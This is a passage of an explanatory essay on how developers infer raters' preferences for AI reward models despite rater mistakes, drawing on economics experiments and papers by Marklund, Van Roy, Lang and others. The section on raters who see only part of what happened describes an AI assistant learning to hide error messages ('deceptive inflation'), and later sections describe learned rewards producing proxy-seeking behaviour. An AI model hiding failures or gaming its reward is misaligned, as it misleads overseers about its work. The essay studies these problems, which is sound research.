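Flipping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest. Wu also used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. When half the labels had been flipped, a model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

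These experiments show that a developer could miss a large number of wrong labels. They don't estimate how many labels are wrong, and the 91% figure is only the share of swaps that participants missed. A misunderstanding that many raters share is more harmful than random flips because it can reverse the majority. The reward models never saw any explanations, so their results are not evidence about whether raters' reasons are reliable.

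### Checking a reason against the text

A reason is most useful when it contains a claim that the developer can check. Suppose that the 40 raters who chose F explain themselves like this:

| Stated reason | Raters |
|---|---|
| F gives the right year | 12 |
| The year is wrong, but a parent can correct it | 10 |
| A child would enjoy F more | 18 |

Looking up the date shows that the first reason is false. If the raters mean what they wrote, at least 12 of the 40 misunderstood something. The ten who mention the error must have known about it when they wrote their reasons, though some may have noticed it only while rereading F to explain a vote they had already cast. The other 18 give a plausible reason that they could have written without looking at the year. So between 12 and 30 raters were unaware of the error when they gave their reasons.

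Raters' reasons can also show how they read the instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, by Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, distinguishes raters who misunderstand a task from raters who face an ambiguous policy. If several raters explain that they took "helpful" to mean "supportive", the developer can check that reading against the instructions.

It is harder to learn what raters value from their reasons. The ten who say that a parent can correct the year may believe it, or they may have liked F's tone and come up with the argument afterwards. Even the 12 who had the wrong date in mind may have chosen F for its warmth and mentioned the year because accuracy sounded like a better reason. The developer can check by telling them that the landing was in 1969 and asking them to vote again, since those who chose F for its warmth would still choose it.

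## Measuring and changing what raters understand

A developer can change what raters understand by telling them the right year before asking them to vote again, or measure what they understand without changing it. The number of raters who missed the error in F only narrows the possible explanations for its 40% share, but if the developer knows which raters missed it, they can count those raters' votes separately from the votes of raters who noticed it.

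### Asking raters about the error

After the vote, the form could ask which answer contains a factual error. Suppose 100 raters respond like this:

| Response | Raters | Of whom chose F |
|---|---|---|
| F contains an error | 50 | 10 |
| Neither does | 38 | 18 |
| C contains an error | 12 | 12 |

Of the raters who spotted the error, 20% chose F, compared with 60% of the rest. The 12 who saw an error in C probably believe the landing was in 1968.

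Asking the question before the vote prompts raters to look for errors. If it comes afterwards, some raters will reread the answers and find an error they missed when they voted. The developer can prevent this by hiding the answers first, but then a rater who noticed the year and forgot it will look like one who never noticed. Some raters who never noticed it will also guess right.

Test questions, which have known answers, measure something slightly different. A developer might show raters two copies of C that differ only in the year. Choosing the wrong copy suggests that a rater doesn't know the date or isn't reading. But a rater who chooses the right one may still overlook the year in F, where warm prose may distract her.

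*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people, including tasks with an objectively best choice. Failing a comprehension check was a good indicator that someone had chosen badly. But the checks missed a substantial fraction of the bad choices, partly because people can understand the options and still fail to work out which one best serves their goals. A check also covers only the facts the researcher thought to ask about.

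Asking raters how sure they are might catch more misunderstandings, but low confidence is hard to interpret. Bernheim and colleagues found that people choosing between gambles often reported low confidence because they couldn't know how a gamble would turn out, or because the options seemed about equally good. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, reply that uncertain outcomes make it hard to know which choice is best. When they offered participants both interpretations, 74% of the relevant responses supported theirs. They agree, though, that low confidence doesn't always indicate a mistake. High confidence isn't good evidence of understanding either, since a rater who wrongly but firmly believes in 1968 will also report high confidence.

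### What employees knew about their health plans

Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, linked the health plans that employees at a large firm chose to a survey of what those employees knew. The firm offered a comprehensive plan and a cheaper plan that made employees pay more of their own medical bills. Both covered the same doctors and treatments. Many employees chose the comprehensive plan although they could have expected to save a lot of money with the cheaper one. An economist who saw only their choices would conclude that they strongly disliked risk.

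The survey went to 4,500 randomly selected employees soon after they had enrolled. About 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Both groups were much more likely to choose that plan than employees who knew that access was the same.

The 2013 working paper by Handel and Kolstad expresses risk aversion as a bet. The average employee has a 50% chance of winning $1,000 and a 50% chance of losing some other amount. The more she dislikes risk, the smaller the loss she will accept:

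| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Health risks and risk preferences | $367 |
| The same, plus inertia | $812 |
| The same, plus gaps in knowledge and expected hassle | $913 |

Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. Most of the change came from allowing for inertia, the tendency to keep last year's plan, which the researchers could estimate without the survey by comparing new employees with existing ones. But adding the survey answers removed about half of the remaining gap, reducing it from $188 to $87. This matters for policy because it also lowered the estimated cost of moving everyone to the cheaper plan, measured as unwanted risk for the average person, from $148 with inertia alone to $62.

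These estimates depend on why some employees knew more than others, and some may have learned about a plan because they had already chosen it. The researchers checked for this but acknowledge that an ideal study would vary factors such as knowledge independently of people's choices. They also warn that in another market, allowing for missing knowledge could raise estimated risk aversion.

The table of raters has the same weakness. If raters who care about dates are more likely to check them, the 20% share for F among the 50 who spotted the error is too low an estimate for the others.

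### Pharmacists and headache pills

A researcher can look at the choices of people who almost certainly know the relevant facts, instead of asking everyone what they know. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, studied American households' purchases of national brands and cheaper store brands. In 2013, one pharmacy chain sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and its own version, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. Pharmacists bought national brands of headache remedies 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

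To attribute this difference to knowledge, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that informed and uninformed shoppers would get the same benefit from a brand, including any comfort it gives them. Several of their findings suggest this is reasonable. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient they were asked about and who considered store brands just as safe, occupation and college education made little difference. Health workers were also no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt or sugar, so their choice of aspirin didn't seem to come from general thrift.

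The results for food suggest that brand loyalty isn't always a mistake. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average consumer. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2% less likely to buy the national brand. If chefs also pay extra for most brands, other shoppers probably don't do so just because they are misinformed.

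Historians of spaceflight are the obvious experts for the Moon-landing answers, but they may mind wrong dates more than parents do. So if only 10% of them chose F, misunderstanding might not account for all of the other 30 percentage points of F's vote. To check, a developer could show historians and parents a warm recipe with a small error, point out the error to everyone, and see whether the historians penalize it more. If they do, part of the gap on the Moon landing probably reflects the historians' stronger preference for accuracy.

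### When experts disagree

Experts can serve as a benchmark only where they mostly agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared several kinds of annotator on political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, classified 100 texts from each of 14 studies. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers to classify 20 of the texts from each study, the 10 on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. Five subject experts classified these same texts for two of the studies.

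| Share of pairs giving the same label | Texts where models agreed | Texts where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

With two possible labels, people who chose by coin toss would agree half the time, so the experts did little better than chance on the contested texts. They were also no more consistent than the students. The crowd workers disagreed often even on easy texts, which suggests that many were careless or hadn't understood the task. The expert figures come from only 40 texts, but they suggest that hiring experts fixes disagreement caused by carelessness or misunderstanding, but not disagreement over contested texts.

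Clearer instructions helped with the second kind. For one study, the researchers rewrote the coding rules with more explicit definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, so some of the increase may have come from working on the rules together. But the clearer rules also improved the crowd workers' coding.

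Higher agreement after a change in the rules doesn't necessarily mean that raters now share an opinion. They may be following a rule they disagree with, as with the definition of "helpful" on page four.

### A note about the year

To find out what uninformed raters would choose if they knew the facts, a developer has to inform some of them. Suppose a random half of the raters are shown a short note above the two answers that gives 1969 as the year of the first Moon landing. Without the note, 50% of raters notice the error and F gets 40% of the votes. With it, 90% notice the error and F's share falls to 24%.

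As before, let g be the share choosing F among raters who miss the error, and v the share among those who see it. Then

0.40 = 0.5g + 0.5v

0.24 = 0.1g + 0.9v

The first equation gives g = 0.8 − v. Putting this into the second gives 0.24 = 0.08 + 0.8v, so v = 0.2 and g = 0.6. The votes alone allowed a range of values for g and v, and the note narrows it to this pair. If everyone understood, 20% of raters would choose F.

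This solution works only if the note informs raters without persuading them. The raters it helps must also resemble those who already understood, so that v is the same for both groups. Raters who still miss the error despite the note must resemble the others who missed it without the note, so that g stays the same too.

Persuasion could easily go undetected. Suppose the true values are v = 0.3 and g = 0.5. F would again get 40% of the votes without the note, and it would get 32% with it. But if some raters take the note as a hint, as they might with highlighted dates, and 8% of all raters switch to C as a result, F's share falls to 24%. The developer would again calculate that 20% of informed raters prefer F, when the right figure is 30%. The same could happen if an AI system pointed out errors to raters.

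If the note only informs raters, it is still useful even when the groups differ. Without the note, half the raters haven't made an informed choice, and by Horowitz and Manski's formula, the share who would choose F if everyone were informed could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. With the note, only 10% of raters haven't made an informed choice, and the range narrows to 14–34%.

Asking both groups which answer contains an error would narrow it further and test whether the groups are alike. The results might look like this:

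| Per 100 raters | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the error | 50, of whom 5 chose F | 90, of whom 17 chose F |
| Missed the error | 50, of whom 35 chose F | 10, of whom 7 chose F |

The totals are still 40 and 24 votes for F. Because the developer assigned the note at random, the 90 raters who saw the error with it should include about 50 who would have seen it anyway, and about 5 of those 50 should choose F. The other 12 votes for F come from the 40 raters who saw the error only because of the note. So 30% of the raters who needed the note chose F, compared with 10% of those who didn't, and the assumption that the two groups are alike would be false. But the developer would still know that 17 of every 100 raters see the error with the note and choose F. The share of all raters who would choose F if informed therefore lies between 17% and 27%, depending on how the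 10 who missed the error even with the note would choose if they understood it.

### Choices that stay the same

A note like this one works only for a misunderstanding the developer already suspects. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) start instead from choices that vary with an irrelevant feature, such as which option is the default or comes first in a list. They call this feature a frame and assume that anyone who would choose the same option under every frame really prefers it.

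Usually each person chooses only once, so researchers can't directly observe who is consistent, meaning who would make the same choice under either frame. But if a frame pushes everyone in the same direction, anyone who chooses against it must be consistent. In a 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck apply this to pension enrollment at a large American company. When employees had to sign up for the plan, 49.1% joined. When the company enrolled them automatically, 14.1% opted out. Goldin and Reck therefore infer that 49.1% would join under either policy and 14.1% would stay out under either. Of this combined 63.2% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 77.7% (49.1/63.2) prefer to be in the plan.

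The remaining 36.8% follow the default, so their choices don't show what they want. The share of all employees who prefer enrolment could therefore be anywhere from 49.1%, if none of these followers prefer it, to 85.9%, if they all do. Groups that were less sensitive to the default also tended to like the plan more, which suggests that followers like it less than other employees do. When Goldin and Reck assumed that followers and non-followers of the same income, age, sex and race have the same preferences, they estimated that 75% of all employees prefer enrolment. They estimated 69% using another model, in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them.

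A developer could treat an answer's position on the screen as a frame. Suppose that F gets 48% of the votes when it appears on the left and 32% when it appears on the right. If every rater who is sensitive to position favors the left, 32% of raters would choose F on either side and 52% would choose C on either side. Among the 84% who are consistent, about 38% choose F.

This calculation can't detect an error that raters miss, because F has the wrong year whichever side of the screen it appears on. The earlier test for raters who favour one side has the same limitation. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach fails when people make the same mistake under every frame.

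They also describe ways to change how susceptible people are without changing what those people want, such as giving them more time or simplifying the forms. They call such a change a "decision quality instrument", and it works much like the note about the year. It identifies preferences only for the people it affects, like the 40 newly informed raters. To test whether it also changes what people want, they suggest trying it where the frame has no effect. A developer could put the note above a version of F that dates the landing to 1492. If every rater can already see that error, the note gives them no new information, and any change in their votes would suggest persuasion.

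### Generosity towards a computer

Some economists have tested for confusion by removing the motive that a choice is supposed to reveal. In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. In a typical version with four players, every dollar in the pot grows to $1.60, which the players share equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets back only 40 cents, so someone who only wants to maximize their earnings should contribute nothing. Most people contribute something, which looks like generosity.

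Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had some people knowingly play with computers. Nobody else could benefit from these players' contributions, yet they gave about half as much as people in groups of humans. The researchers concluded that confusion accounts for about half of the apparent cooperation. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) found that many people matched the contributions of computers, just as supposedly fair-minded people match those of other humans. They also found that the usual control questions didn't guarantee that players understood the game.

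Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave participants a card they could exchange for $2, so differences in taste could not explain a wrong answer. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell the card, and a random draw then set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as their price, they sold the card and received the offer, not the price they had named. The best strategy is to name exactly $2, because a higher price risks missing an offer above $2 and a lower one risks selling the card for less than it is worth. Many named other prices, and some seemed to think they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale.

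An analyst who didn't know the card's value would have interpreted these prices as preferences. Cason and Plott suggest that similar misconceptions may explain other results that economists attribute to unusual preferences. One candidate was the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports a robust effect even among people who had shown they understood the procedure. Finding confusion in an experiment therefore doesn't prove that confusion caused the result.

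The equivalent of a computer partner for raters would be a task in which warmth can't matter. The developer could show raters F and C and pay them a bonus for identifying the factually correct answer. A rater who still picks F has missed the error or believes the wrong date. But the bonus might make raters check more carefully than usual, so this test could underestimate how many missed the error when they voted.

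### Boxes without risk

A recent dispute over attitudes to risk shows that a study's conclusions can depend heavily on how researchers treat people who fail a comprehension check. People often value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance of $25 at less than its average payoff of $22.50. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, explains this pattern by how people weigh probabilities. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, argues that much of it comes from mistakes people make because the options are complicated.

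Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes, some containing money, with one opened at random to determine the payment. He then described a riskless "mirror" with the same boxes that paid their average. Ten boxes of $25 and 90 empty ones are worth exactly $2.50 as a mirror, yet on average people overvalued the mirrors much as they overvalued the lotteries. People who made larger errors on mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoff.

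Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to participants' confusion. Before the experiment, participants had answered comprehension questions about both kinds of payment, and 75% made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. A Data Colada blog post about the reanalysis adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

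Confused people can produce the pattern by guessing. If their guesses are spread evenly between $0 and $25, they average $12.50, which is far above the correct value of a mirror with 10 full boxes and far below that of one with 90.

In his *Initial Reply* to the comment, Oprea (2025) objects that the questions were meant to train people, who could retry each one until they got it right, and that errors fell sharply along the way. Excluding everyone who made a single error would therefore remove many people who understood by the time the experiment began. He also shows that even among people who made no errors, the average valuations of mirrors still followed the pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. About 75% of the deviations from the correct value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

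The median and the average can both be accurate figures for this group. If most people valued mirrors correctly and some made large errors, the median would match the correct value and the average would not. The direction of the errors doesn't show whether people used a shared rule of thumb or guessed, because nine in ten guesses spread evenly between $0 and $25 would be above $2.50.

Later work mostly supports the critics. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below ten such boxes, and that the rest gave valuations much closer to the correct amounts. Bernheim and colleagues ran their own experiments, highlighting the absence of risk and checking whether each person had understood each task. When people weren't confused, two familiar patterns of risky choice persisted in the risky tasks but were much weaker in the riskless ones.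 This suggests that dislike of risk is at least partly a real preference. Comprehension checks miss some mistakes, though, so some may remain in the risky tasks.

Developers face the same choices when they discard votes from raters who fail a check. A strict rule may remove people who have since learned what they needed to know, while a loose rule leaves guesses in the data. The raters who pass may also have different values from those who fail, as the newly informed raters did in the table.

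### Letting raters talk to each other

Raters who disagree can also inform each other. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowd workers discuss cases they had answered differently. The workers did a fairly objective task, identifying relations described in a text, and a more subjective one, detecting sarcasm. Discussion made answers more accurate. Whether a group reached agreement depended partly on why its members had disagreed and on how well they discussed the case.

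In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to identify the source of uncertainty before choosing a remedy. Their raters gave a range on a scale instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the rater finds the item ambiguous, while narrow ranges that are far apart suggest that raters disagree. They then added context to ambiguous items and had raters discuss disputed ones. This reduced uncertainty about the most uncertain items in two tasks, rating the similarity of words and the toxicity of online comments. But a rater who is sure of a mistaken fact, such as a wrong date, would give a narrow range, so her misunderstanding would count as disagreement until someone corrected it in discussion.

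Agreement after a discussion may come from new information or from conformity. Suppose that the developer puts raters into random groups of five. As in the worked solution, half the raters have seen the error, and F gets 20% of the votes among those who know about it and 60% among the rest. F's share after the discussion depends on what happens in the groups:

| What happens in each group | Votes for F afterwards |
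|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything, and everyone adopts the majority's vote | 32% |
| Anyone who saw the error tells the others, and each person then votes independently | 21% |
| Anyone who saw the error tells the others, and everyone then adopts the new majority's vote | 8% |

In the first case, F loses support only because it starts out as the minority choice. A developer might mistake this for learning. In the second, about 97% of groups include at least one person who saw the error, so almost everyone learns about it. Support for F ends up close to 20%, the share of raters who prefer it once informed. In the third, raters understand as much as in the second, but conformity hides most of the remaining difference in values.

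To distinguish these cases, the developer could have raters exchange written reasons without revealing how many people support each answer, and then vote again in private. The developer could also look at groups in which only one person had seen the error. If the other four change their votes, they have probably learned something, whereas conformity would push the one person towards the other four. A few days later, the developer could show each rater a different answer with the same wrong year and ask her to find any errors. A rater who had learned the date should spot the mistake, but one who had only gone along with her group probably wouldn't.

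## Models that separate a rater's beliefs from their goals

A rater can read both answers correctly and still be wrong about their consequences. Some raters noticed that the year in F was wrong but chose F anyway because they expected a parent to correct it. If parents rarely do, those raters chose F because of a false belief, and pointing out the wrong year wouldn't change their minds. Several models are designed to infer what such raters want despite their false beliefs.

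### What has happened and what comes next

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study choices between short stretches of a system's behaviour, such as a robot's first few moves. In their example, a rater wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She may think that the left edge of the grid is a dead end, or that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

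Here is a version with invented numbers. A corridor has seven cells, the robot starts in cell 2, and the treasure in cell 7 is worth 10. Each step costs 1. Path A takes one step left to cell 1, and path B takes two steps right to cell 4. Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways a rater might score them:

- The partial return adds up the rewards so far, which here are only the step costs.
- The cumulative advantage adds up how far each step falls short of the best available step, given what the rater believes about the corridor.
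- The bootstrapped return adds the rewards so far to V, the rater's own estimate of the rewards still to come from the final cell.

| Score | Rater who believes the left end is a dead end | Rater who believes it leads to the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A −1, B −2 | A −1, B −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | A −2, B 0 | A 0, B −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | A 3, B 5 | A 8, B 5 |

The partial return favours A whatever the rater believes, although a rater who expects a dead end is unlikely to choose A. The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return both predict sensible choices and give the same gaps between A and B, but they lead to different conclusions about the rater's goals.

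Suppose there is a wall on the left and the rater doesn't know about it. A developer who interprets her votes as cumulative advantages has to assume she does know. Her preference for A then makes sense only if moving left is rewarding in itself, and a robot trained on that reward will keep pushing against the wall. A developer who uses the bootstrapped return can instead explain her vote by a high V for cell 1, without adding any reward there.

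### Recovering goals from mistaken raters

Comparisons between paths that end in the same place separate goals from beliefs, because V is the same for both paths and cancels. Suppose the robot goes from cell 3 to cell 2, either directly or with a detour through cell 1. The direct path loses 1 point and the detour loses 3, so the direct path scores 2 points higher whatever the rater believes about the left end. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she chooses it 88% of the time. If she valued a visit to the left end at more than 2 points for its own sake, she would usually choose the detour.

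Once the developer knows the rewards, they can use other comparisons to infer what a rater expects, without asking about the corridor. Someone who believes that the left end leads to the right end chooses A over B 95% of the time, which is a log odds of 3. A's lower step costs account for 1 point, so V must be 2 points higher for cell 1 than for cell 4. Someone who expects a dead end chooses A 12% of the time, so by the same calculation, V is 3 points lower for cell 1.

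Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result from two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function r expresses the rater's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them, so that she prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward.
- **Alignment.** The rater imagines how each stretch of behaviour would continue. She prefers one stretch to another exactly when she prefers the endless future that begins with it and continues as she imagines. In the future she imagines, the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

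According to their theorem, some pair (r, V) then reproduces all her preferences between stretches of behaviour. In every such pair, r also represents her preferences between endless futures, even if the continuation she imagines is completely wrong. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone is compatible with any goal, because the axioms exclude raters who choose against their own goals. The long-run condition also excludes a rater who thinks one path would leave things permanently worse, for example because a system deleted the only copy of a file.

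In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The raters compared short random paths. About 15,000 choices from either rater were enough to recover the shared goal with a typical error of 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. To make the task harder, the researchers had left out all pairs of paths that ended in the same cell. In a further test, using only pairs that ended in the same cell made learning faster, especially when the rater's estimates of future reward were large.

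The developer needs to know how the rater scores what she sees, but not what she believes. If she ignores the future, the method still works, because V is 0 everywhere. The method can fail if she scores by cumulative advantage and her beliefs are false. Such a rater might approve of a robot that pushes against the left wall even after watching it stay in place, because she judges the move by where she thinks it leads. Marklund and Van Roy rely on raters responding to the outcomes they are shown.

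A developer could apply this to the Moon-landing answers by extending both into longer conversations that end with the child knowing the right year. A rater's preference for F would no longer depend on her guess about what the parent will do. Making the endings identical would be hard, though, since a child who enjoyed the story might also want to hear more about space. The method also wouldn't help with a rater who overlooked the year, because she is wrong about what has already happened.

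### Rewarding a step towards the goal

Raters who think ahead can cause problems for training even when their beliefs are true. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that when the developer interprets these raters' choices as reflecting partial returns, the learned reward can include some of the value that the raters see in getting closer to a goal.

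Their example has three states. A system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. With the numbers used here, each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of taking it to a stepping stone with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a reward of 100 and leads straight back to the common state. A system that always moves on averages a reward of about 0.97 per step.

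Suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 5 because raters like to see the system get there. Under these learned rewards, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying earns 5. The trained system therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Any learned reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone would have the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

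Marklund and colleagues also prove that standard training can produce such rewards. If raters compare single steps from the same starting state, both options have the same reward so far, and the votes depend only on V. Training that leaves out the future then learns V as if it were the reward.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a learned reward function, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that might keep persuading a patient to put off washing their hands for a minute, but never build up to the longer periods needed for a cure. Similarly, if raters choose warm answers because they think children remember those answers better, a chatbot could learn to be warm whether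 or not the child learns anything.

### Starting with a guess about beliefs

The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* starts with a prior probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, and updates it according to how well that combination predicts a person's actions. In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have been avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route. If he knew the noodle shop was closed, his route gives no evidence of how much he likes noodles.

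The researchers asked 40 people to explain this route, and the three most common kinds of explanation were the three the model rated highest. In another test, someone went to a donut shop twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the cafe, since he might have given in to temptation, and 54% of 50 people also thought he preferred it. These results show that the model's guesses resemble people's, but not that they are right, because the person in the examples was invented and had no real preferences to check.

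The prior matters most when different explanations predict the same choice. Suppose a developer thinks a rater is three times as likely to value accuracy but mistakenly think the year was 1968 as she is to know the right year but prefer warmth. If both kinds of rater would choose F equally often, her vote for F leaves the odds at 3 to 1.

To learn more, the developer needs a choice on which the two kinds of rater would differ, such as a warm recipe with an error that the rater is sure to recognize. If a rater who values accuracy would choose that recipe 10% of the time and one who prefers warmth would choose it 80% of the time, a vote for it changes the odds to 3 × 0.1 against 0.8, or 3 to 8, so warmth is now the more likely explanation. A developer who had ruled out the false belief from the start would have concluded this after the vote for F, without good evidence.

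### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who can't see everything a system did. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a rater who finds no message about a package may think the assistant never tried to install it, when it tried and failed.

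If a rater isn't suspicious enough, standard training rewards the assistant for hiding failures, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". A rater who is too suspicious can cause "overjustification", in which the assistant produces long logs just to prove it did the work, even though she would rather not read them.

The developer may be unable to identify what the rater wants even when he or she knows exactly how likely the rater thinks each possible course of events is, given what she saw. With that knowledge, the developer can treat her votes as judgments of expected value, but different sets of values can produce the same expected value. For example, a successful installation might produce the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, and the rater might think the two equally likely. If she values that log at 5, the developer learns only that her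 values for the two possibilities average 5. She may value both at 5, or value the installation with error messages left on at 0 and the one with them switched off at 10.

Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the rater's beliefs, a developer can't detect a change in her values if its expected effect under those beliefs is zero for everything she might see. A system trained on the wrong values could therefore still learn to hide errors.

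Lang and colleagues tested training that accounts for the rater's beliefs, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. It found the best behaviour in three of four cases, while standard training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the votes in that case were also compatible with other values.

Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the correct beliefs would have left no ambiguity about those values. In practice, a developer would have to find out what each rater believed. They acknowledge that people don't assign probabilities to every detail of a complex situation, and suggest modelling people's beliefs about the features that matter to them.

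### An unnoticed flaw in code

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a rater scores an output by adding up the features she believes it has, each weighted by how much she likes that feature. The features she believes it has may differ from the ones it really has.

In their example, a rater scores four pieces of code, only one of which has a security vulnerability, and she doesn't notice it. Even a developer who knows exactly what she noticed can't tell from her scores whether she likes or dislikes vulnerabilities, or how strongly, because she never thought she was looking at one.

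Suppose she gives the vulnerable code a score of 4 because she thinks its only relevant feature is that it is valid. The developer then adds a fifth piece of code, which is also valid but has a vulnerability she notices, and she scores it −3. A vulnerability therefore lowers her score by 7, so the developer can infer her informed preference about the earlier code, a score of −3, without correcting her mistake.

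This calculation depends on knowing what she noticed. If the developer had only the first four scores and wrongly assumed that she had seen the vulnerability, her score of 4 would imply that vulnerabilities don't bother her at all. The same assumption would produce a contradiction once the fifth score was included, because two pieces of code with the same features would have scores of 4 and −3.

A developer could find out what raters noticed by asking them, as in the earlier example where the form included a question about which answer contained an error. Lang and Forré propose using AI models instead. A capable model's internal representations would supply the features an output really has. The features the rater believes the output has would come from the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version of the model.

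The model wouldn't need to use the rater's own concepts, as long as a weighted sum of its features could reproduce each of them, for both the real output and her beliefs about it, and her scores then left no ambiguity. But a model might imitate a rater's answers while representing the flaw she missed. Lang and Forré call this part of their proposal speculative and haven't tested it. Raters would also need to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, since otherwise their scores would contain no information about how much they mind it.

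### Adjusting for how much a vote should count

A developer could also model only how reliable a rater is likely to be, without inferring the rater's beliefs. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes using a model of the rater's knowledge and judgment to adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well the rater's feedback is expected to match their true values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

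Giving accuracy more weight is an improvement only if informed raters would want that much weight on it. Suppose a developer expects raters to be half as sensitive as usual to differences involving dates, and so doubles the score gap inferred from their votes. C's lead over F rises from 0.405 to 0.81. If the raters had checked the dates carefully, 0.81 would be twice the true lead. If 60% of them had instead chosen F because they missed the wrong year, the same adjustment would double F's lead. To reverse the ranking, the developer would need to know both that the raters were unreliable and which answer had benefited from the missed error.

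## Training on non-experts' judgments of hard tasks

Most people could find the wrong year in F if they looked for it, but few could find a gap in a legal argument or a rare bug in a long program. Raters also tend to check less when checking is harder. When they can't find an error or don't check, they have to rely on what they can judge, such as whether an answer is clear, confident and detailed. They all see the same polished text, so they tend to make the same mistake.

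### When most raters miss the same flaw

Suppose F and C are now two computer programs. F is tidy and well explained but fails on rare inputs, while C is plain but works. Each rater has a 60% chance of missing the bug. Raters who miss it choose F, and the rest choose C.

A panel of five picks F if at least three members miss the bug, which happens 68% of the time. With 101 raters, it happens 98% of the time. If each rater had only a 40% chance of missing the bug, the panel of five would pick F 32% of the time and the panel of 101 only 2%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger panel is more likely to be right if each member is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. Raters can share an error without influencing one another, because the same bug is hard for all of them to see.

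A reward model trained on these votes scores F 0.405 higher than C, and extra votes only make that estimate more precise.

Real tasks mix easy and hard flaws, which can hide the problem. Here is how often raters would pick the better program:

| Pairs of programs | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug, missed by 10% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Hard bug, missed by 60% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
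| Half of each | 65% | 65% | 51% |

Here, a panel of 101 raters does worse than a single rater, although a developer who knew only that raters were right 65% of the time might expect the panel to be right almost always.

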